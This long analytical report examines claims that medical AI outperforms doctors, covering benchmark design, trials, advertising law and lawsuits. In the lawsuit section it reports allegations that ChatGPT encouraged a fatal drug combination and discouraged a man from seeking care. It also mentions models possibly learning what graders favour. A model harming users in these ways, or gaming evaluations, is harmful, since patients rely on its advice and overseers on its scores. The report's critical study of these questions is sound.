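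Eight weeks after each appointment, the researchers looked up the final diagnosis in the patient's chart. It was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 90% of cases and among the top three in 75%. These figures aren't comparable with MAI-DxO's 85.5%, because MAI-DxO had to commit to one diagnosis, while AMIE could be right with any of several. A graph comparing them would repeat Natera's mistake.

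Three clinicians then rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans against those of the doctors who saw the patients, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses, or in whether the plans were appropriate and safe, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

This is not evidence that AMIE is as good as a doctor at diagnosis. The researchers chose a sample of 100 patients for feasibility, but that is too few to rule out an important gap. For example, if two separate groups of 100 cases both came out 75% correct, the confidence interval would run from 12 points worse to 12 points better. A study like AMIE's, in which the AI and the doctors assess the same patients, can be more precise, but it would still need a margin set in advance to support a claim of parity.

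The doctors also didn't work independently of AMIE. The clinic sent each doctor AMIE's transcript and list of possible diagnoses before the appointment, and a doctor who read them may have borrowed from them, making the two sets of diagnoses more alike. The doctors wrote the charts too, so AMIE's suggestions may have influenced the final diagnoses that the researchers used as the answer key. But the doctors had the advantage of a real appointment, in which they could ask their own questions and order tests, while AMIE had only the chat. The study can't separate these effects. A cleaner design would randomly withhold the transcript from half the doctors until they had written down their own diagnoses.

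The patients were also easier to handle than the general public. All were existing patients of the practice with a single complaint, and staff had already decided that none needed emergency care. The researchers excluded people who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint or did not speak English as their primary language, and they required everyone to use a computer instead of a phone.

Even so, this study is a better guide to everyday medicine than Microsoft's, because real patients brought their own problems. In earlier tests with actors playing patients, AMIE had matched primary care doctors and in some respects beaten them. In the clinic it had no significant advantage in diagnosis, and the doctors did better on practicality and cost. The comparison is rough because both the version of AMIE and the test conditions had changed. Still, a company whose system beat doctors in simulated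 consultations should be slow to claim that it outperforms them in practice.

Pooling studies in a meta-analysis would make the average more precise but would not solve the comparator problem. If most of the studies compare AI with doctors working on written cases without references, the pooled result describes how AI compares with doctors under those conditions.

The NOHARM benchmark of July 2026 mainly compared AI systems with each other. *A new medical AI study found the same flaw* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that 76.6% of the harmful errors were omissions, in which a system left out something the patient needed. A study that supports a superiority claim by counting only wrong statements would miss most of these errors and favor a system that says little. Lazarus also reports that doctors equipped with AI give better care than doctors without it, which supports a claim about doctors using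 AI but not a claim that AI is better than doctors.

| Study | What it compared | The strongest superiority claim it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nori and colleagues | MAI-DxO and 21 generalists without references, on difficult published cases | More accurate than unaided generalists on cases of that kind |
| Brodeur and colleagues | AMIE's pre-visit chat and doctors who had received its transcript, for 100 patients | None over doctors; the doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective |
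| NOHARM, as reported by Lazarus | Several AI systems, on 1,100 real cases scored for harm | Doximity's system scored best among those tested |

The studies in the table support the claim that an AI system can beat experienced generalists by a wide margin at solving hard written cases. They don't support a general claim that AI diagnoses better than doctors. Microsoft's study used a model from early 2025, and newer models would probably do better on the same test.

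### When a competitor sues

Companies can sue competitors for false advertising under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, and the wording of the claim affects what they have to prove. If Larch's maker says "Larch is more accurate than doctors," a rival has to show that it isn't, probably with a study of its own. If Larch's maker says "a study shows that Larch is more accurate than doctors," it has made an establishment claim, and the rival can win by showing that the study doesn't prove this, without finding out who is more accurate. Guardant attacked Natera's chart in much this way.

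Microsoft's announcement contains an establishment claim because King and Nori wrote "we show that" before giving the 85% figure. A rival could argue that the study doesn't show an advantage over doctors as they normally work. Microsoft would reply that it had disclosed how the doctors in the study worked.

However, a claim to beat doctors has no obvious plaintiff, because a competitor has to show commercial harm. *Novo struggles once again to allege deception by sellers of compounded drugs* (2026), an August post on Rebecca Tushnet's law blog, describes a court that was inclined to presume harm because the advertisements compared the sellers' drugs directly with Novo's. Novo still lost, because it had not adequately alleged that the advertising was false or misleading. An advertisement that says Larch beats a named rival would probably create the same presumption. One that says Larch beats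 doctors names no company, so a rival AI developer would have to show that it lost customers as a result, and a medical practice would have to show that it lost patients.

The same court thought that federal drug law might prevent it from deciding whether the sellers needed clinical trials before making weight-loss claims. If Larch became a regulated device, a rival who argued that Larch's maker needed a trial could face a similar objection and have to leave that argument to the FDA.

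### Bayer v. Johnson & Johnson

A dispute between two drug companies shows how much a competitor has to prove to stop a superiority claim. Bayer and Johnson & Johnson (J&J) sell rival drugs for a type of advanced prostate cancer. J&J promoted a study of patients' records in which people on its drug had a 51% lower risk of death than people on Bayer's. Bayer asked a federal court in New York for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the claims while the case went on. The judge refused in April 2026, as Tushnet's blog explains in *Bayer can’t enjoin J&J’s cancer superiority claims by showing methodological disputes*.

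The study did not randomly assign patients to the drugs. During the study period, doctors mostly prescribed Bayer's drug for a use the FDA had not yet approved, and Bayer argued that these patients were frailer, couldn't tolerate J&J's drug, and were more likely to die anyway. The criticism was plausible, but Bayer's experts admitted that they had no data showing its patients were sicker. J&J's expert calculated that a hidden difference could explain away the result only if it made patients both 350% more likely to get Bayer's drug and 350% more likely to die, and Bayer didn't rebut this.

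Bayer also objected to the database and to how J&J had summarized survival over 24 months. Bayer had used the same data and the same type of summary in its own research, which weakened both objections.

The closest question was whether J&J could say that its drug "reduces" the risk of death. The judge thought "associated with a reduction" would have been more apt for a study that wasn't randomized. But the claim was aimed at doctors, J&J had described the study as "real-world" at least 14 times in the press release, and Bayer had no evidence that doctors were misled. The judge accepted the 51% figure because doctors know that a relative reduction isn't an absolute one. Survival was about 92% on one drug and 86% on the other, a difference of 6 percentage points.

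The judge left open how much protection a company's press release gets when it reports scientific conclusions. J&J wanted the rule from *ONY v. Cornerstone*, which would have required Bayer to prove that the data were fraudulent or that J&J had misdescribed its methods. Under other decisions, a competitor can win by showing that a study's flaws are so severe that it can't support the claim. Bayer failed under both tests. The ruling was on a preliminary injunction, so it doesn't finally settle whether J&J's claims were true.

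So a rival can't stop an AI company's superiority claim just by listing possible biases in the study, and the company is in a much stronger position if its announcement describes the study and its limits. To challenge Microsoft's fourfold figure, a rival would need data, for example from a study in which similar doctors took similar cases with their usual references and did much better. Rivals that advertise their own benchmark scores would also get the reply Bayer got.

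J&J's case is less reassuring for claims made to the public, because its main defenses depended on readers who knew what an observational study was. Someone who uses Copilot to ask about a rash is unlikely to know that a comparison "on NEJM cases" leaves out ordinary illnesses. The FTC could also ask whether specialists in diagnosis would accept this comparison as support for what the announcement conveys. If it conveys something as broad as "better than your doctor," they probably wouldn't.

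### OpenEvidence and Doximity

The lawsuit between OpenEvidence and Doximity might have shown how courts treat advertising by medical AI companies. Doximity reports that OpenEvidence sued it in June 2025 and that it filed counterclaims in September, including false advertising under the Lanham Act, violation of Massachusetts consumer protection law, and defamation. In January 2026 the judge let all of Doximity's counterclaims go ahead but dismissed the advertising counterclaims of its subsidiary Pathway Medical.

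It's unclear whether the dispute was about accuracy. Doximity's annual report doesn't identify the advertising it objected to. Van Alstin's *Doximity and OpenEvidence sue each other in spat over medical AI* describes an accusation that OpenEvidence spread misinformation to harm Doximity and take its most talented employees. The alleged misinformation could have been about how well either product works, but it could equally have been about business matters. The January ruling meant only that Doximity's allegations were sufficient to proceed, and the settlement that Hughes reported on October 20 left the question open.

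Nine days later, Hughes (2026), in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*, reported on new Doximity research in which the company's tool for verifying medication doses outperformed general-use AI models. Doximity called those models rife with errors. The company is claiming superiority over rivals based on its own test. The rival developers are in a better position than Bayer was, because they can run dosing questions through their own systems and Doximity's and grade the answers. To let them check its result directly, Doximity would have to publish the questions, the answer key, the model versions and the instructions it gave each model.

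## Whether test scores predict results with patients

Microsoft's published cases and Doximity's dosing questions both test what a system writes in reply to a well-prepared question. Patients benefit only if the advice is right for them and somebody acts on it. Researchers have studied these later steps several times, and the results are much less impressive than the test scores.

### How HealthBench works

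OpenAI released HealthBench, the best-known medical benchmark for chatbots, in May 2025. Older tests such as MedQA use multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations, and the model has to write the next reply in each. OpenAI built it with 262 doctors from 60 countries, and it has about 48,000 scoring criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

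Each HealthBench conversation has its own criteria, which might reward including a necessary fact or avoiding jargon. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) explains that another model, GPT-4.1, decides whether the reply meets each criterion. The score is the points earned as a share of the maximum.

Suppose a parent asks Larch about a child's fever. The doctors award 10 points for listing the signs that need emergency care, 6 for asking the child's age and 4 for plain language, and they take off 8 for recommending aspirin, which can be dangerous for feverish children. A plainly worded reply that asks the age but doesn't mention emergency signs earns 10 of the 20 points, or 50%. A plainly worded reply that lists the signs but doesn't ask the age and recommends aspirin earns 6, or 30%. An average of 50% doesn't mean that half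 the replies were right, and a model can make up for a dangerous omission with points for other things.

Some newer benchmarks are stricter. PhysicianBench, described in *InclusionMed* (2026), tests an AI agent on 100 cases in a simulated patient-record system. The cases have 670 checkpoints in total, and the agent fails a case if it misses any checkpoint in it. With about 6.7 checkpoints per case, an agent that passed 95% of checkpoints would complete only about 71% of cases if its mistakes were independent.

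HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's successor to HealthBench, tests replies to clinicians. OpenAI chose its 525 cases from 15,079 conversations, according to *MDIA* (2026), a paper on a rival diagnostic system. In about a third of the cases, doctors had looked for the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI overrepresented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. The scores therefore can't show how often a model does well in ordinary use.

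### What the laboratories report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, gives scores out of 100 on four versions of the test. The Hard version uses 1,000 difficult conversations, and the Consensus version uses only criteria that at least two doctors have validated.

| Model | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus | Professional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
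| GPT-5.5 | 56.5 | 31.5 | 95.6 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 33.1 | 95.5 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 36.6 | 95.5 | 64.7 |

These figures are adjusted for length, because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. On the Professional version, OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowered GPT-6 Astra's score by 3.5 points. The adjustment can change which model scores higher. On the original HealthBench, GPT-5.5 led GPT-5.6 Sol 58.4 to 55.6 before the adjustment but trailed Sol afterward. A company that hadn't committed to a method in advance could advertise whichever result it preferred.

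On September 22, 19 days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised Astra's scores because it had misconfigured the test. Any advertisement quoting the old figures would have become inaccurate that day.

Comparing scores between laboratories is riskier still. The LLM Stats leaderboard *HealthBench Professional* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 0.660, or 66.0 out of 100, which looks slightly better than Astra's 64.7. But LLM Reference, a model directory, warns that OpenAI's HealthBench figures aren't comparable with those in Anthropic's system cards.

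OpenAI also used the Professional version to compare ChatGPT for Clinicians with doctors when it launched the product in April 2026. The product scored 59.0, while replies by doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4, the model inside the product, scored 48.1 on its own, so most of the lead over doctors came from what OpenAI had built around the model. The doctors' score does not mean they were usually wrong. A doctor answering a colleague may skip points the colleague already knows, and the criteria may give credit only for stating them.

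OpenAI's claims to the public are broader. In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026), it said that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. It reported that, on every criterion, physicians preferred replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model available to free users, to replies that other physicians wrote without AI. It also said that the share of health replies with at least one flagged factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months.

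That last figure is close to an accuracy claim because it comes from real use. But OpenAI didn't give the starting rate, so the rate could have fallen from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%. With billions of health messages a week, even a rate of 0.29% would mean millions of flagged replies.

### The Oxford study

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) describes a 2024 study by Oxford researchers that tested whether people make better decisions with a chatbot's help. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios about a health problem at home and asked them to choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and to name the conditions they had considered. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly a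 search engine or a trusted website.

Given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The comparison group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

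The transcripts show where the models' advantage disappeared.

| Stage | At least one relevant condition |
| --- | --- |
| Model reads the whole scenario | 94.9% |
| Model mentions one while chatting with a participant | About 69% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | Under 34.5% |

The larger drop in accuracy came after the model had suggested a correct condition. The scoring explains some of this drop, because one correct condition was enough and participants named 1.33 conditions on average, while the models suggested 2.21. But participants also chose poorly from the suggestions. About 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, and the share rose to only 39% among those participants kept.

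Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model got more than 80% of the questions right, while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded on the matching scenario. Simulated patients, played by a language model, were also poor predictors. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but did well on different scenarios than real people did.

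The participants weren't ill, and the researchers paid them £2.25 each. Someone with real chest pain might read the answer more carefully, or panic and read it less carefully. The study is still good evidence against treating a model's own score as the score a person would get using it.

### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested it without users in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They gave it 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations, and collected 960 replies. Three physicians had independently decided how urgent each case was.

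ChatGPT Health did well on cases of moderate urgency but recommended too low a level of care for 52% of emergencies, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. It also overstated the urgency of 65% of non-urgent cases. Medical Brief's *ChatGPT Health fails to ID emergencies* adds that the tool recognized textbook emergencies such as strokes. The emergencies it missed included diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. DHInsights describes a case in which the tool explained the signs of early respiratory failure and then advised the patient to wait.

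That last failure resembles one in the Oxford study, where the models named a relevant condition in nearly every case but chose the right level of care only a little more than half the time. A benchmark that mostly tests medical knowledge would not reveal this weakness.

The 52% figure is less precise than it would be if the 960 replies had come from 960 separate cases. They came from 60, only some of which were emergencies, and if the model gets a case wrong, it may do so in most of that case's 16 variations. A new set of cases could produce a noticeably different rate, though probably not a low one.

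OpenAI responded that it welcomes independent research, according to The Gentle Light's *ChatGPT Health misses many medical emergencies, study finds*. It gave a more substantial answer in a June post, reporting that physicians had found GPT-5.5 Instant less likely to miss a warning sign or a needed referral than older models or doctors writing replies. This is evidence of progress, but OpenAI chose the conversations and ran the comparison. Outsiders could test whether the newer model has improved by giving it the same 60 cases, plus some new ones in case the old ones are now in its training data.

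### The Penda Health clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma see most patients. It built AI Consult, a tool that uses an OpenAI model to read what the officer types into the patient's record and warn of possible mistakes. OpenAI studied the tool with Penda and called the difference between what models can do and how people use them the "model-implementation gap."

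The first study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025), covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. It reported that officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, as judged by physicians who reviewed the visits. All the officers who answered a survey about the tool said it had improved their care.

A later trial tested a nearly identical tool running on GPT-4o. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others.

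The raw percentages slightly favor working without AI, but the clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and only 24 in the other. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the tool may have helped a little or not at all.

Experts reviewed 2,000 visits from the trial and were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and the treatment plan when the officer had the AI tool. They also examined 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in about 20% of those cases and ignored it in 23%. The experts considered the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified 72% of the time.

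Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Epocrates that "translating those gains into measurable patient benefit is much more challenging." One reason is that about 98% of patients did fine without AI. The researchers' best estimate of the benefit was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 22,000 patients to detect a fall from 2% to 1.5%, before allowing for each officer treating many of them. Detecting modest differences in rarer events, such as hospital admissions, would take more than 100,000 patients.

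Individual patients may still have benefited. A Penda clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have missed a baby's heart defect on any other day, and she credited the tool with catching it. A case like that can matter enormously to one family without changing an average that mostly reflects patients with fevers and coughs.

When OpenAI launched its health care products in January 2026, it cited the first Penda study as showing that its technology reduced diagnostic and treatment errors, according to HIT Consultant (2026). That was a fair summary of the evidence at the time, although a hospital might have read it as a promise that patients do better. Repeating the claim without mentioning the trial that came out in June would now be harder to defend, because the FTC judges evidence in light of everything else scientists know.

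Other studies of clinicians using AI had similar results. Bean and colleagues cite one in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which a language model improved doctors' diagnoses only marginally. In both, the AI did better alone than the doctors did with its help. Agweyu and colleagues cite two more randomized trials from 2026, one of a chatbot that helps move patients from primary to specialist care and one of a primary care chatbot designed with the community it serves.

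### Why scores and results diverge

Users often leave out information the model needs. The Oxford researchers closely read 30 conversations, and 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant added more later, sometimes because the model asked. Better models should remove much of this problem by asking better questions. The physicians who reviewed GPT-5.5 Instant's replies found that it was less likely than doctors or older models to leave out a necessary question. But they judged written replies, and nobody had to answer the questions.

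Users also ignore good advice, and giving the model more medical knowledge won't fix that. The Penda officers dismissed sound warnings even though they had clinical training and the patient in front of them. Clearer wording may help, and so may a better product. For example, the record system could ask for a reason before an officer closes a serious warning. Benchmark scores wouldn't reflect either change.

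Test writers also choose cases that have answers, which makes tests less representative of real complaints no matter how good the model is. Three doctors revised each Oxford scenario until they agreed on the right level of care, so participants never faced a problem on which doctors would disagree. Many real complaints are vague, and some go away before anyone finds the cause.

Some test questions may be in the training data. Licensing exam questions have circulated online for years, and HealthBench has been public since May 2025, so each new generation of models has had more opportunity to learn from it. Prior exposure to the questions can't explain the models' 94.9% in the Oxford study, because the researchers wrote new scenarios. OpenAI also uses physicians' feedback both to shape ChatGPT's answers and to write evaluation criteria, so a model could learn what graders like without ever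 seeing a test question. OpenAI says that gains on HealthBench Professional have predicted gains on other tests that it keeps out of training, which is reassuring, but OpenAI also designed and ran those tests.

Grading criteria can also be wrong. *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026), a position paper, compared the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional with medical guidelines. Of the 985 clinical criteria, guidelines supported 881 and contradicted 28, so a model could lose points for following a guideline. Some of the 28 may be errors in the check, which relied partly on an AI model and may have been wrong up to 3% of the time. OpenAI believes that the original HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling, the point at which flaws in the scoring hide any further improvement. This problem grows as models improve, because the differences between them shrink while the flaws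 stay the same size.

The length adjustment penalizes long replies, which discourages padding but could also reward a model for leaving out a warning. In the NOHARM study, most harmful errors were omissions.

Test scores may also not predict results in a different population. HealthBench doesn't cover guidelines specific to China, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese alternative. A model that gives excellent advice in Boston may recommend a drug that a clinic in rural Kenya doesn't stock. Newer models seem to handle this better, since physicians who rated GPT-5.5 Instant found that it more often adapted its replies to local health care. Penda gave AI Consult instructions based on Kenya's national guidelines. Neither change shows how common each disease is among a company's users, which affects how many of the model's warnings will be false alarms.

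An average can also hide unreliable behavior. Two participants in the Oxford study described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of research, reports that HealthBench scores fell by a third when researchers measured worst-case performance instead of the average. Newer models may well be more consistent, but OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra gives only averages. Patients usually ask once, so a worst-case figure would be more useful to them.

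### In defense of benchmarks

The Penda trial finished enrolling patients in July 2025, and its results appeared in June 2026. By then OpenAI had released several newer models. A company can run a benchmark on a new model before releasing it, repeat it after every update, and give an older model the same questions. Researchers can also include as many emergencies in a benchmark as they like, whereas a clinic might wait months to see one case of respiratory failure.

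A bad score is often more informative than a good one. A model that gives the wrong advice when it has all the facts in one clear paragraph will probably do no better with a frightened person who leaves half of them out. The ChatGPT Health study, a kind of benchmark, exposed a problem without putting any patient at risk. Good scores deserve more caution because they provide little evidence about the steps that follow.

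Benchmark results are also enough to support claims about test scores. OpenAI could advertise that "GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional, our own test of written replies to clinicians, after an adjustment for length." The words "our own" matter because, as *MDIA* notes, a developer that publishes the test and sells the model may have a conflict of interest.

### Letting a score stand in for a trial

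Doctors accept some measurements, called surrogate endpoints, in place of health outcomes. Drug companies can often show that a drug lowers blood pressure instead of counting strokes, because many trials have shown that lowering blood pressure reduces strokes. A benchmark score could become a surrogate endpoint if companies showed that higher-scoring systems lead to better results for the people who use them.

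Larch's maker could begin with a study like Oxford's, randomly assigning people to five versions of Larch with widely different benchmark scores and measuring how often each group chose the right level of care. Suppose each extra 10 points on the benchmark raised the share of people who chose correctly by 4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 2 to 6. A new version that scored 5 points higher would then probably raise that share by 1 to 3 percentage points. If the interval included zero, the company couldn't rely on the score to predict people's choices and would have to test each version with users.

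Testing an assistant with members of the public would not cost much for a company that advertises to millions of people. Detecting an increase from 45% to 50% takes about 1,600 answers per version, or 8,000 for all five. At Oxford's rate of £2.25 for two scenarios, paying the participants would cost about £9,000. Oxford collected its data in under two months.

Such a study would support claims about people's decisions, but not about their health. To support health claims, at least one version would need a randomized trial with real patients, ideally where bad outcomes are more common than at Penda. Ranji's commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*, also treats performance in real-world triage as the decisive test. Larch's maker could also use the confirmation stage in the FDA's discussion paper to check how well the benchmark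 predicts results.

The score could then replace a new trial as long as the new version scored within the range the company had studied, and the product and its users stayed much the same. A model with a far higher score would need a new study, because nobody would know whether the pattern continued. A model would also need one if its developer had trained it to do well on the benchmark, since its score could rise without any change in the advice that people follow.

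## Whether inflated claims distort safety and deployment decisions

An inflated medical claim affects safety only if somebody acts differently because of it. A patient might rely on a system, a hospital might buy it, a government might loosen the rules for it, or the developer might release it before its own evidence justifies doing so. To show that a claim distorted any of these decisions, researchers would have to know what people would have decided without it, and hardly anyone has studied this. There is much better evidence that companies exaggerate and that people sometimes decide badly than that the exaggeration causes the bad decisions.

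### Patients who rely on a system

Suppose Larch tells a woman with a swollen calf that she has probably strained a muscle. She can't judge the answer herself, so her trust in it depends on what she already believes about Larch. If she has read that Larch is "more accurate than doctors," she may skip the appointment that would have found a blood clot.

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach tested whether a model's stated accuracy affects people's trust in it. Laypeople predicted the results of speed dates, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answers. The researchers randomly varied the accuracy they stated for the model. Both the stated accuracy and the accuracy participants saw in practice affected their trust. Because the stated accuracy was randomly assigned, the study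 shows that it caused differences in trust, although the effect may not be the same in medicine. Patients might rely even more on an advertised figure, since they seldom learn whether an answer was right.

Two experiments on medical advice seem to conflict. *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar et al., 2025) found that 300 participants couldn't reliably tell an AI's answers from doctors' answers, and that they trusted inaccurate AI answers about as much as doctors' answers. But in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024), 2,280 people received identical advice with different labels, and those who thought an AI had helped write it found it less reliable and were less willing to follow it.

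A likely explanation is that people trust fluent text and distrust the label "AI." Advertising that says AI beats doctors could remove that distrust, which would be useful if the system were good but dangerous if it weren't. Doctors' trust also depends on presentation. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found that physicians modestly preferred an agent built on OpenAI's o3 to a version that only reasoned and to the older GPT-4o, but it compared systems, not advertisements. The missing experiment would randomly assign people to see different advertisements, show them all the same wrong answer, and ask whether they would still see a doctor. It would cost little more than the Oxford study of chatbot users did.

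Three lawsuits against OpenAI in 2026 allege serious harm to people who relied on ChatGPT. In May, the parents of Sam Nelson, 19, sued over his death from an accidental overdose a year earlier. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take Xanax for nausea caused by kratom, an herbal product with opioid-like effects (Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose*, 2026). He had also been drinking. The chatbot allegedly suggested a dose and noted that the combination was unsafe, but didn't warn that it could kill him (eMarketer's *New OpenAI lawsuit puts ChatGPT Health under scrutiny*). OpenAI replied that Nelson had used an earlier version, that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, and that it keeps improving the system's responses to people in distress (Çıtak, 2026).

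Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in July, accusing it of practicing medicine without a license. He says ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, nearly killed him. OpenAI says it does not intend ChatGPT to replace medical professionals (CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026)). According to the complaint, ChatGPT first told Winters to see a physician, but later dropped that advice, recommended specific drugs and encouraged him to ignore friends and family who wanted him to get care (eMarketer's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*). In the third suit, David Rosenthal of Washington state says ChatGPT helped him choose medications and doses before he was hospitalized with mental health problems (CBS News' *ChatGPT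 gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026)).

If the allegations are true, they show that some people relied on ChatGPT when they shouldn't have, but not that an advertisement persuaded them to. Nelson had used ChatGPT since high school, and according to Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026), the complaint says he told his mother that it had access to "everything on the Internet" and so "had to be right." He could have formed that belief through everyday use. Three lawsuits also can't show how common such reliance is among people who ask ChatGPT about health.

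OpenAI's argument in court that nobody should treat its product as a doctor is still awkward for its marketing. In June it announced that physicians had preferred its free model's replies to other physicians' replies. The company is asking users to follow its disclaimer despite that comparison.

### Hospitals that buy a system

A hospital that believes an inflated figure, as Pieces' customers may have, could pay too much, choose the wrong product or let staff check the output less.

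Phoebe Clark, Jayne Kim and Yindalon Aphinyanaphongs (2023) compared companies' marketing with the FDA's clearance summaries for 119 devices. The marketing didn't match the summary for 15 devices, about 13%, and another 8 cases were debatable. They mainly checked whether advertised AI features appeared in the summary, so the 13% doesn't measure how often companies exaggerated accuracy. They didn't study purchases, so their work can't show that a mismatch led any hospital to buy a device.

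Some buyers seem to discount the marketing. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), an interview study of AI agents in health care, found a gap between marketing and practice. Hospitals use most "agents" for closely limited tasks and leave the judgment to staff. "We don't like autonomy here," one interviewee said.

The best-documented overstatement involves a model from Epic, a leading US supplier of hospital record software, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who has the condition than to a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and reported an AUC of 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction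 Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of patients with sepsis. Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Much of the gap may come from timing. When Wong and colleagues also counted scores from up to three hours after sepsis began, the AUC rose to 0.80, close to Epic's own figure. But by then a doctor may already have noticed the illness and ordered tests or antibiotics, and the scores could reflect those orders. Epic objected that the researchers hadn't tuned the model as hospitals are supposed to before using it.

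Nobody has shown that the higher AUC led hospitals to adopt the model. It came with record software they already used, and the news site STAT reported in 2021 that Epic had offered hospitals financial incentives to adopt its tools. Convenience and money could explain the decision even if the AUC had no influence.

In 2022 Epic released a revised model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Since the start of 2025, federal rules have required makers of certified record software to tell customers how built-in predictive tools were developed and tested, though in December 2025 the government proposed dropping that requirement. Paige Nong and colleagues found in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025) that 65% of hospitals used predictive models and that only 61% of those had tested the models'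 accuracy on their own data. Better-funded hospitals were more likely to run such tests, so a shortage of staff may explain the lack of testing better than trust in vendors does.

A record of how hospitals choose medical AI products is missing. Researchers could give purchasing committees realistic proposals for the same product, randomly vary the claimed accuracy, and see whether the committees ask for less evidence or plan less monitoring when it is higher.

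### Governments that loosen oversight

Utah's decision to relax its rules for a medical AI company is unusually well documented in public. In January 2026 the state began letting a system from Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, most for chronic conditions. It agreed not to enforce some licensing rules against the company for a year.

Doctronic's proposal, attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), relied on a study of 500 urgent-care video visits. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits, and its treatment plan was consistent with the clinician's in 99.2%. Experts who reviewed the mismatched diagnoses judged Doctronic's better in 36.1% of them. The company concluded that its system could make clinical decisions comparable to those of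 human providers. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, co-authored the study.

The two percentages imply that in at least 91 of the 500 visits, the AI and the clinician disagreed about the illness but still chose compatible treatments. That is plausible in urgent care, where many ailments get the same advice. Renewing a prescription is a different task, because the system has to decide whether a blood pressure pill that suited a patient last year still does, and the answer may depend on a kidney test it hasn't seen. A study of urgent-care visits doesn't measure how well the system does this.

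On launch day, a Deseret News (2026) story about renewals listed among its key points Doctronic's statement that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. The story gave the figure without the urgent-care setting or the 81%, so readers could easily have taken it as the accuracy rate for renewals.

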